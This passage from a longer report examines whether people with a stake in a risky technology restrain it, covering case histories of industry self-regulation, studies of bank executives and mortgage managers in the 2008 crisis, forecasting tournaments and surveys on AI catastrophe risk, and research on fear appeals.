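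In 2021, Jia Yuan Loke studied when private actors restrain a risky technology without much help from the government. He was a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He collected 20 possible cases, spent an hour or two on each and scored them on whether private actors led the effort, whether the danger fell on third parties and whether the case involved technology. He kept six that seemed relevant to AI and well enough documented.

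The two most successful cases were Asilomar and the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research out of German hands. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to withhold an important result, and the National Academy of Sciences and the journals later organised a system for holding back sensitive papers.

From the six cases Loke drew five conditions that seem to make such efforts more likely:

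- People can see that the risk is real.
- The government may step in if they do nothing.
- The field or industry is small.
- Gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers, support the effort.
- Some highly respected scientists support it too.

Four companies had 80 percent of the market for synthetic DNA, and the large drug companies that bought from them pressed them to screen their orders and customers. A similar effort at self-regulation failed in nanotechnology, where the danger was less visible. Governments usually turned the private rules into official ones afterwards, though the official guidance on synthetic DNA was weaker than the industry's own rules.

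Loke derived the conditions from the cases they are supposed to explain, so a fair test needs a case he did not use, such as Ethyl in 1925. The workers' deaths were on front pages, New York City and New Jersey had banned leaded petrol, three companies controlled the product, and eminent professors at Harvard and Yale opposed it. At least four of the five conditions held. The industry suspended sales for some months and then sold the additive for another half-century. The conditions may help start restraint, but they don't make it last when the product is very profitable and the harm is hard to see. INPO has lasted, but a regulator backed it the whole time.

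### The limits of case histories

Researchers choose such cases by hand, and their choices largely determine how responsive leaders appear. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which contains the chapter on leaded petrol, acknowledges that most of its cases are warnings that led to no preventive action. Someone who read only that collection would conclude that leaders rarely act on warnings. Loke's collection leans the other way because Loke searched for examples of self-governance. Both collections are as selective as the critics' lists of false alarms, so neither can show how often leaders act on warnings.

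Hindsight also affects how people describe a case. Kraus's remark about a creeping poison stands out because he was right, but the same executives may have received letters about dangers that came to nothing, and historians have little reason to look for those. People who know how a case ended more readily judge that the risk was "salient" or that the leaders "knew". Loke admits that his ratings are highly subjective and says he is wary of inferring causes from a chronological story.

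These cases are also too few to separate causes that occurred together. DuPont gave up CFCs after new evidence, a treaty and the prospect of selling substitutes had all arrived within three years. The utilities that founded INPO had just seen an accident, were under pressure from a presidential commission and were not competing with one another.

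## Statistical studies of people who stood to lose

Alan Greenspan ran the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, for 18 years and often argued that banks understood their own risks better than any regulator could. On 23 October 2008, a few weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, he told a committee of Congress that he had been wrong to presume that self-interest made banks the best protectors of their own shareholders (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators*, 2008). He said he was in "shocked disbelief" and still did not fully understand why that protection had failed.

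Greenspan had presumed only that bankers would look after their own companies, which is a weaker assumption than the self-interest claim. He gave the committee two reasons they had failed to. Many firms that bundled home loans into securities thought they could sell the securities too quickly to put their own capital at risk, so they had no incentive to check the quality of the loans. Banks also held too little capital because they relied on risk models that generally used data from only the previous two decades, which he called a period of euphoria.

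Giving people more to lose corrects bad incentives, such as a lender's incentive to sell a bad loan when he makes money on the sale and the buyer bears the loss. But it may do nothing about the mistaken beliefs of a banker who keeps such a loan because he trusts a faulty model.

The 2008 financial crisis is an unusually good test of whether people with more to lose take more care. Case histories such as leaded petrol involve only a few leaders, and historians have to guess how much each had at stake. In 2008, nearly a hundred large American banks went through the same crash. They had to publish what their top executives owned, and their share prices showed how badly each bank did.

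### Chief executives and their shares

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, collected data on 98 large American banks, including investment banks, and had complete figures for 95 of their chief executives. They added up the shares and options each one held at the end of 2006. Their main measure of an executive's stake was how many dollars he would gain from these holdings if the bank's share price rose by 1 percent.

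The median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, and a typical chief executive's holdings were worth about eight times his pay for the year. Richard Fuld of Lehman held $911.5 million, and James Cayne of Bear Stearns, another investment bank, held more than $1 billion.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives had more to lose. If a large stake made people careful, those banks should have done best. After adjusting for bank size and a few other differences, they found that a stake one standard deviation larger, or nearly five times as large, was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. Profits relative to shareholders' capital were 10.5 points lower. The pattern was much the same without the investment banks, so Lehman and Bear Stearns do not explain it.

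The result depends partly on how one measures a stake. The percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned was not significantly related to share returns, and it was related to profits only when Fahlenbrach and Stulz excluded the investment banks. It is safer to conclude that larger stakes did not help than that they did harm.

The chief executives could have protected themselves by selling their shares in time, but more than three-quarters of them reported no sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also searched the filings for hedging contracts, which would have covered a fall in the share price, and found none. The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, about half of what they had held. The median loss was $5.1 million. Most of their options were also no longer worth exercising.

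Fahlenbrach and Stulz think these executives most likely took risks that looked profitable for shareholders at the time but turned out badly. One crash isn't enough to tell whether the risks were foolish, since the same banks might have done best if house prices had kept rising. A chief executive who thinks like a shareholder may also take risks that are bad for everyone else, because limited liability (the problem with Shavell's electric utility) leaves other people to bear some of the losses.

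A large stake may also be a result of optimism. Most of the value in these portfolios was in shares and options that the executives held voluntarily, and someone who believes his bank is safe has less reason to sell. That would weaken the self-interest claim, because the people with the most to lose from a venture would often be those who worry about it least.

### What mortgage traders did with their own homes

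Chief executives may have been too far from the mortgages to notice problems. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, therefore studied middle managers who bought, sold and priced mortgage securities. They inferred the managers' beliefs about house prices from what the managers did with their own homes. A trader might sell a bad security to earn a bonus, but he has no such reason to buy a house just before prices collapse.

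Cheng and colleagues took 400 managers from the registration list for an industry conference in Las Vegas in early 2006 and used public records to trace the homes each bought and sold from 2000 to 2010. For comparison, they did the same for 400 analysts who studied company shares and 400 lawyers of similar age in the same places. The analysts worked for similar firms and also received bonuses, but they did not cover housebuilders, and none of the lawyers specialised in property.

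If the managers knew that a crash was coming, they should have sold homes during the boom, or at least avoided buying more. The table shows transactions per 100 homeowners in each group.

| | Mortgage managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought an extra home or moved to a dearer one, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
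| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The mortgage managers did not sell early, and in all three years they bought more than either of the other groups. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest difference is between the managers and the analysts in 2005, when prices were close to their peak. In 2004 and 2005, the gap between these two groups was wider in Southern California than in New York, where the boom and the crash were less extreme.

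The managers' purchases cost them money. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's results with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned at the start of 2000. By the end of 2010, trading had left all three groups worse off, and the managers had done 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than managers at firms that invested in them, though the issuers might be expected to have known best what the securities contained.

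If the managers had seen the crash coming but bought houses anyway because their bonuses were so large, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of that. The managers' average income on mortgage applications rose by 37 percent during the boom, and their average ratio of home price to income went from 3.2 to 3.4, although the income data are rough. Many managers then sold these homes in 2007 and 2008, often after losing their jobs, so they had probably expected their high pay to last.

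Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments. Some managers may have bet against housing there, though this was difficult and expensive. The managers were also unlikely to be subprime borrowers, the people with poor credit whose loans went bad first. A manager could therefore know that the loans he handled were terrible and still expect his own house to keep its value. This could explain the emails, revealed in later lawsuits, in which people who put together mortgage securities called them garbage.

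### Why a larger stake may not help

These two studies suggest that people can have a lot to lose and still misjudge the danger. Having more to lose makes people more careful only in proportion to the risk they see. Suppose a banker has $10 million in his bank and thinks the chance of ruin is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 10. He estimates his expected loss at $10,000 instead of $1 million. If his stake grew to $100 million, his estimate would rise to $100,000, still only a tenth of the correct figure for the smaller stake.

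A larger stake gives a person more reason to check his estimate, but a home was already a large part of a typical manager's wealth, and the managers worked with mortgage information every day. Perhaps nobody could have recognised the bubble from the information available then. In that case the managers were not careless, but their self-interest still did not protect them.

Greenspan's remedy was to make firms keep a meaningful part of the securities they issued. This would have discouraged firms from selling loans they knew were bad. It would have done much less to restrain firms that believed in their own products, and might even have increased their losses.

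Bad incentives and mistaken beliefs are hard to separate, because incentives can shape beliefs. Someone whose income depends on selling mortgages has a reason to think well of them, and may come to do so sincerely. Suleyman's pessimism aversion could have a similar origin. Cheng and colleagues could not tell why the managers were so optimistic, but they suspect that groupthink and wishful thinking contributed. They doubt that changing how banks pay people would be enough to prevent another crisis.

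### The money that executives had already taken out

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) used company filings from 2000 to 2008 to add up what the top five executives at Lehman Brothers and the top five at Bear Stearns had received in cash bonuses and from selling shares. The paper was a response to the many commentators who cited the fortunes that Fuld and Cayne lost as proof that bad incentives had not caused the crisis. It objected that they had left out the money executives made before the banks collapsed.

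| | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Share sales, net of purchases | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Total | $1.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Value of their holdings in early 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |

Both teams therefore took out much more than they had started with, while shareholders who held on from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their investment. Fuld alone received about $461 million from shares and $62 million in bonuses. The executives did not have to return any bonuses when the profits behind them disappeared.

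Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, because they would have sold the rest of their shares if they had. But they argue that the executives could still have had a reason to run too large a risk of a collapse at some unknown date. Suppose a strategy earns a bank's shareholders an extra $1 billion a year but has a 10 percent chance each year of destroying the bank, which is worth $20 billion. The shareholders should refuse, because their expected loss is $2 billion a year. But an executive who gets an extra $15 million a year in bonuses and would lose $100 million in shares should accept, because his expected loss is only $10 million a year (leaving aside any future pay he would miss). If the bank then fails, outsiders may conclude from his $100 million loss that he cannot have known about the risk.

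The two sets of figures hardly conflict, because Fahlenbrach and Stulz track the executives' wealth from the end of 2006, close to the peak, while Bebchuk and colleagues start in 2000. Fuld could lose more than $900 million on the shares he still had and also keep the half a billion dollars he had already taken out.

The studies disagree about what drove the risk-taking, and neither settles the question. If cash bonuses had made executives reckless, banks that paid larger ones should have done worse, but Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no such pattern after adjusting for other differences between banks. However, they looked only at bonuses for 2006, leaving out years of earlier bonuses and share sales. Bebchuk and colleagues covered the whole period, but only for two banks, which they chose because both had collapsed. They acknowledge that the executives may simply have failed to recognise the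 risks.

The best evidence for mistaken beliefs is that the mortgage managers lost money on their own homes, which bonuses do not explain. But those managers did not run Lehman. A reasonable guess is that both explanations are partly right, and that years of large payments made it easier for executives to believe the business was sound. Both explanations count against the self-interest claim. If the executives misjudged the danger, they did so despite having a fortune at stake, and if pay was to blame, they had less to lose than their shareholdings suggested.

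### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. After that, chemical companies could hardly have missed the danger, and the public distrusted all of them. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reports that the American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes for its members. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, notes that they have appeared only in industries that citizens and governments distrust.

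Like the nuclear operators who set up their own inspectorate, the chemical companies had a selfish reason to care about one another's conduct. But Responsible Care had no explicit penalties for members who ignored its codes. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the pollution records of members and non-members. They found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

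Lenox discusses three problems that could explain this result. Companies with poor records have a lot to gain from a respectable label, so the programme may attract them. Members can neglect the codes and still use the label. Companies that stay out also benefit if the industry's reputation improves, and they pay nothing for it. In each case a company can understand the danger and still leave the expense to others, so the problem is bad incentives rather than mistaken beliefs. Responsible Care also spread to other countries. In *Policing Pollution*, a study for an Australian research council, Cunningham (1994) had already identified collective-action problems of this kind in the programme.

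The comparison does not prove that Responsible Care made any member's pollution worse, because companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their pollution. Members did not necessarily get dirtier over time, either. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes Lenox's view that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

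By 2002 the trade association had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would check. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He has found that the more successful programmes tend to use impartial checks and depend on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. So a shared interest in safety can support a system of rules, but the system probably also needs someone who can catch and punish companies that cheat.

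### Losing money and losing one's life

Evidence from bankers who lost money may not apply to leaders who would lose their lives. Cayne sold his last shares in Bear Stearns for $61 million, so he was still very rich after losing more than $900 million. None of these studies can test whether fear of death makes people more careful, because the people in them stood to lose only money, a house or a job.

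Banks could also hope for a rescue. The government gave money to 54 of the 98 banks in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample. The relation between chief executives' stakes and profits was about the same in those banks as in the others, but this comparison doesn't identify which banks had expected help. If some bankers took risks because they expected the state to save them, they would have less reason to take similar risks with human extinction, which nobody could rescue them from.

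The evidence also comes from a single crisis. All 95 banks faced the same fall in house prices, so they are much less informative than 95 separate disasters would be. In a different crisis, the chief executives with large stakes might have been the careful ones.

These differences weaken the comparison more as evidence about bad incentives than as evidence about mistaken beliefs. A leader who would die in a catastrophe has a strong reason to look for warning signs, but may not have enough evidence to recognise them. The banks had two decades of data, but their models still failed because those decades included no crash like the one that was coming. Leaders would have even less evidence about a new technology that has never caused a catastrophe.

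## Forecasting tournaments and surveys: who judges the odds better

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, has found an indirect way to test whether people who warn of catastrophe misjudge the odds. It asked both worried and unworried people to estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2100 and to forecast ordinary events due within a few years. It can score the short-range forecasts and check whether the worried people did worse.

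### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly about politics and economics over periods of up to two years. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens, climate change or existential risk in general.

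Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them online, in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and revised them. FRI next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members of the merged groups debated their forecasts and revised them again. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

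A prize for accuracy is of little use for a question about 2100 because it would come too late. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) therefore recommends reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. FRI used this method for every date after 2030 and also gave prizes for persuasive arguments.

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The Black Death would not have counted as a catastrophe because it took decades to kill about 20 percent of the world's people, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out.

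The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the AI figures come from a later summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute. Only about 30 AI experts supplied the expert forecasts for AI.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
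| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Even the superforecasters gave a 9 percent chance to an event that would kill more than 800 million people at today's population. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

People who were good at guessing others' forecasts tended to give lower odds of disaster. Among the AI experts, the best fifth at guessing put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24 percent, against 3 percent for the whole group. This gives the optimists some support, but the best fifth was only five people. Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they guess others' forecasts, also has a short track record. The superforecasters did better at it only because they were better at guessing the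 views of other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, since no result would prove them wrong for decades. They found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. That may be a sign of bias, but one would also expect such forecasts from someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it becomes very capable.

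Participants gave more mundane explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, thought there were too many questions to discuss any of them properly. Astral Codex Ten reports that he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, and that many superforecasters told him recent progress in AI was the usual hype.

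The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

### Scoring the short-range forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue.

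Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
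| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but that may be because they expected more from technology in general. They also expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of clean hydrogen. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect rapid progress in it, and for AI that happened to be closer to the truth.

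People who feared catastrophe scored neither better nor worse than the others, and every correlation between short-range accuracy and long-range fear was close to zero. This finding bears most directly on the charge against those who warn of catastrophe, because they should have scored worse if they were generally poor judges of odds. However, accuracy was measured on only 38 questions, and quite a few of them were about things that change slowly or rarely happen.

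### Experts who are still too cautious about AI

Forecasters had underestimated AI before. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt held a contest in which professional forecasters predicted that the best system would score 12.7 percent on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of them thought a score above 20 percent was extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50 percent. Forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's next contest, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

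Since 2025, FRI has surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters every month, along with members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent results like this suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved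 five, and that earlier systems had already solved three between them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of the institute's panel about AGI, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as an AI that anyone can buy and that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050. The superforecasters gave the same probability and expected it in 2047, so they no longer expect slower progress than the experts do.

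FRI also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs for the task. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3.1 hours.

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd judged that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off, with AI experts somewhat better. He found company leaders a little too optimistic, and suggests that what they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. He had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has a reason to like this result, but he also says his own forecasts underestimated the pace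 of progress.

If Todd is right, the people who run AI companies have predicted fairly well what their products will be able to do. That is some reason to trust elites' forecasts of AI capabilities, but it doesn't show that they also know how dangerous those products will be.

### From fast progress to catastrophe

Correctly predicting that AI would win gold at a mathematics contest does not prove a forecaster right about human extinction. For AI to kill everyone, it would have to become far more capable, something would have to direct it to that end, and people would have to fail to stop it. The sceptical teams in the 2022 tournament argued that the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that nobody would put AI in charge of critical systems once the risk was apparent. The worried teams replied that people would hand over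 those systems because AI was so efficient, that safety research was falling behind, and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

Superforecasters and AI experts disagree mostly about what AGI would do. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, compared with 0.225 percent for extinction by AI without the assumption. The corresponding figures for AI experts were 6 percent and 2 percent. Agreeing that AGI will come would therefore reduce the gap between the groups only from ninefold to sixfold.

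In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its expert panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) argues that the panel's slow scenario already describes something close to AGI. If so, the panel has said little about the risk in a world where progress really is slow.

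Benchmark results make the rapid scenario more likely, so they are a reason to move somewhat towards the experts' higher figures. How far to move depends on the 10 percent figure, which no benchmark has tested.

### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times. Its survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) received responses from 2,778 people who had published in leading conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those it contacted. It asked some of them how likely they thought "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species was, and the median answer was 5 percent. It asked others how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcomes, and the median answer was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction,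 so the second figure should be lower. Evidently many researchers have no settled probability in mind, and the wording of the question influences their answers.

The response rate adds more uncertainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that roughly 40 percent of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. If 15 percent of researchers responded, those people are 6 percent of everyone invited. The true share could be anywhere from 6 to 91 percent, depending on what the nonrespondents believe. Neither extreme is likely, but a survey like this cannot establish what the typical AI researcher thinks.

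AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers took part, and their median forecast for when AI would solve an outstanding mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one such problem, but mathematicians have yet to validate it. AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

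*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports one of the first such surveys, questions whether AI experts can foresee AI progress. It cites a long study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation, but suggests that AI might be easier to predict because progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been so regular. FRI's scores are consistent with both points, since the trend lines did well and the individual experts did not beat them.

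Definitions can change the answers even more than wording does. In a study by MIT researchers, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. FRI's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.3 percent. But the MIT study counted a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as catastrophic, a standard that a large financial crash could meet. Comparing the two figures directly would make the experts in the MIT study look like doomsayers, although they may agree with FRI's panel about extinction.

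The format in which people state a probability also affects their estimates. In a public survey that FRI ran alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants much less, but FRI had not tested them.

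### Executives, experts and the public

If elites were systematically complacent, they should give lower odds of disaster than other people do, but the evidence for this is patchy. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute contrasts its panel's 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 with a 25 percent chance of human extinction in the next few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI company. Amodei actually said, in September 2025, that things might go "really, really badly", which could include much besides extinction. Even so, he is far more pessimistic than the typical expert. In September 2026 the leader of one of Anthropic's safety teams publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to a *Bloomberg* report carried by Insider.gr. Jensen Huang, by contrast,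 calls the idea nonsense.

These few people chose to speak up, so their opinions cannot show what most executives or employees believe. They do show that the industry's leaders disagree about the danger despite their strong interest in staying alive. Huang and Amodei, for example, would both die in an extinction and would lose a fortune if governments stopped AI.

In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts and 5,410 other adults. Among the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with only 17 percent of the public. When FRI asked its panel a similar question in 2026, the figures were 57.5 percent for experts, 69.8 percent for superforecasters and 42 percent for the public. FRI recruited its public group largely from people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies, which may explain why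 that group was so much more positive than Pew's.

Experts see more danger from AI than the public does on at least one of FRI's questions, which asked for the chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. People who expect AI to do more good than harm can also expect serious accidents, much as someone can favour air travel and be certain that planes will crash. Many of these experts are evidently both optimistic about AI and worried about disaster, which Andreessen and Huang treat as opposites.

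### Who ends up in the surveys

People who think AI will kill everyone may refuse to help build it, which would leave the industry with employees who think it is safe. People who study a danger for a living may have chosen the subject because it frightened them. These choices could make the two groups' estimates differ widely even if neither group knew anything the other didn't. Suppose 1,000 graduates have seen the same evidence, and half of them put the risk at 20 percent and half at 1 percent. If a tenth of the worried half and four-tenths of the unworried half join AI companies, the average estimate there will be 4.8 percent. If a tenth of the worried half and a hundredth of the unworried half go into safety research, the average there will be 18.3 percent.

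The industry can also attract worried people. Suleyman said he stayed in it partly to influence it, and a company like Anthropic, which often talks about danger, presumably appeals to applicants who are worried too. So selection may make employees too calm at one company and too alarmed at another.

The 2022 tournament shows signs of selection bias. Tetlock's team had advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Many members of the effective altruism movement work on existential risk, and about 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A commenter on FRI's announcement added that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed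 were unusually open to strange ideas. At least some of the gap between the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent could therefore come from who took part.

Differences in knowledge could also explain part of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed AI experts about the arguments for danger and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Warners can read this as a sign that the arguments persuade people who study them, though a sceptic can reply that only people who already find the arguments plausible bother to study them. Researchers could test this by teaching the arguments to randomly chosen AI experts and seeing whether their risk estimates rise.

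### What no score can settle

Even waiting until 2100 would do little to show whether superforecasters or AI experts judged the risk of extinction better. Suppose someone finds the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent and the experts' estimate of 3 percent equally credible. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, her confidence in the superforecasters should rise from 50 percent to 0.9962/(0.9962 + 0.97), or 50.7 percent. AI's medal at the mathematics olympiad, which the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent, is much stronger evidence. The same calculation puts her confidence in the experts at 79 percent, but this applies to their forecasts of AI progress, not of extinction.

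The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such figures at all. They argue that no validated model or method supports an estimate of the probability of extinction by AI, and that a government must be able to explain why it restricts people's freedom. They wrote the essay in 2024 and reposted it two years later because they thought the estimates had become no more rigorous. Narayanan advises FRI's panel and thinks forecasting is valuable in general.

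They are right that these numbers are opinions, however precise they look, but this is as true of low numbers as of high ones. An official who ignores Amodei's 25 percent because nobody can validate it has no better reason to rely on the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, or on Huang's view that the risk is nonsense.

Smaller disasters may provide a partial test. Assuming that an AI-driven event will at some point kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, FRI's experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that one would happen by 2031. A run of such events, or a long absence of them, would show whether forecasters overestimate the harm from AI, but it would be much better evidence about accidents on that scale than about one that kills 800 million people.

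## Experiments on what alarming messages do to people

A well-calibrated warning can still do harm if the people who hear it give up. For more than seventy years, psychologists have tested whether frightening messages, mostly about health, make people act or avoid the subject. More recently, researchers have run similar experiments on climate change and a few on AI.

An alarming message can affect four things that people tend to confuse: how frightened its audience is, their efficacy (the belief that they can do something that works), what they do, and whether they stay distressed for months or years. Suppose a council warns two neighbours that the river will flood. One is terrified, fills sandbags all weekend and calms down once they are in place. The other feels hardly any fear because he decided at once that nothing would hold the water back. The first neighbour would score higher on a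 questionnaire about fear, although only the second has lost hope.

### Why fear sometimes leads to action

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes as one of the most widely applied theories of frightening messages. In this model, people who feel threatened try to control the danger if they think they can do something about it, and otherwise try to control their fear. For example, a smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung may call a helpline, but one who has already failed to quit five times may turn the page or decide that the advertisement exaggerates.

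Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described the second kind of response in 1953. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they found that anxious listeners might stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or forget the message and play down the threat. Pessimism aversion, as Suleyman describes it, looks much like these reactions.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 127 articles, which contained 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended. That puts a typical person who saw it ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group. The effect was larger under some conditions than others:

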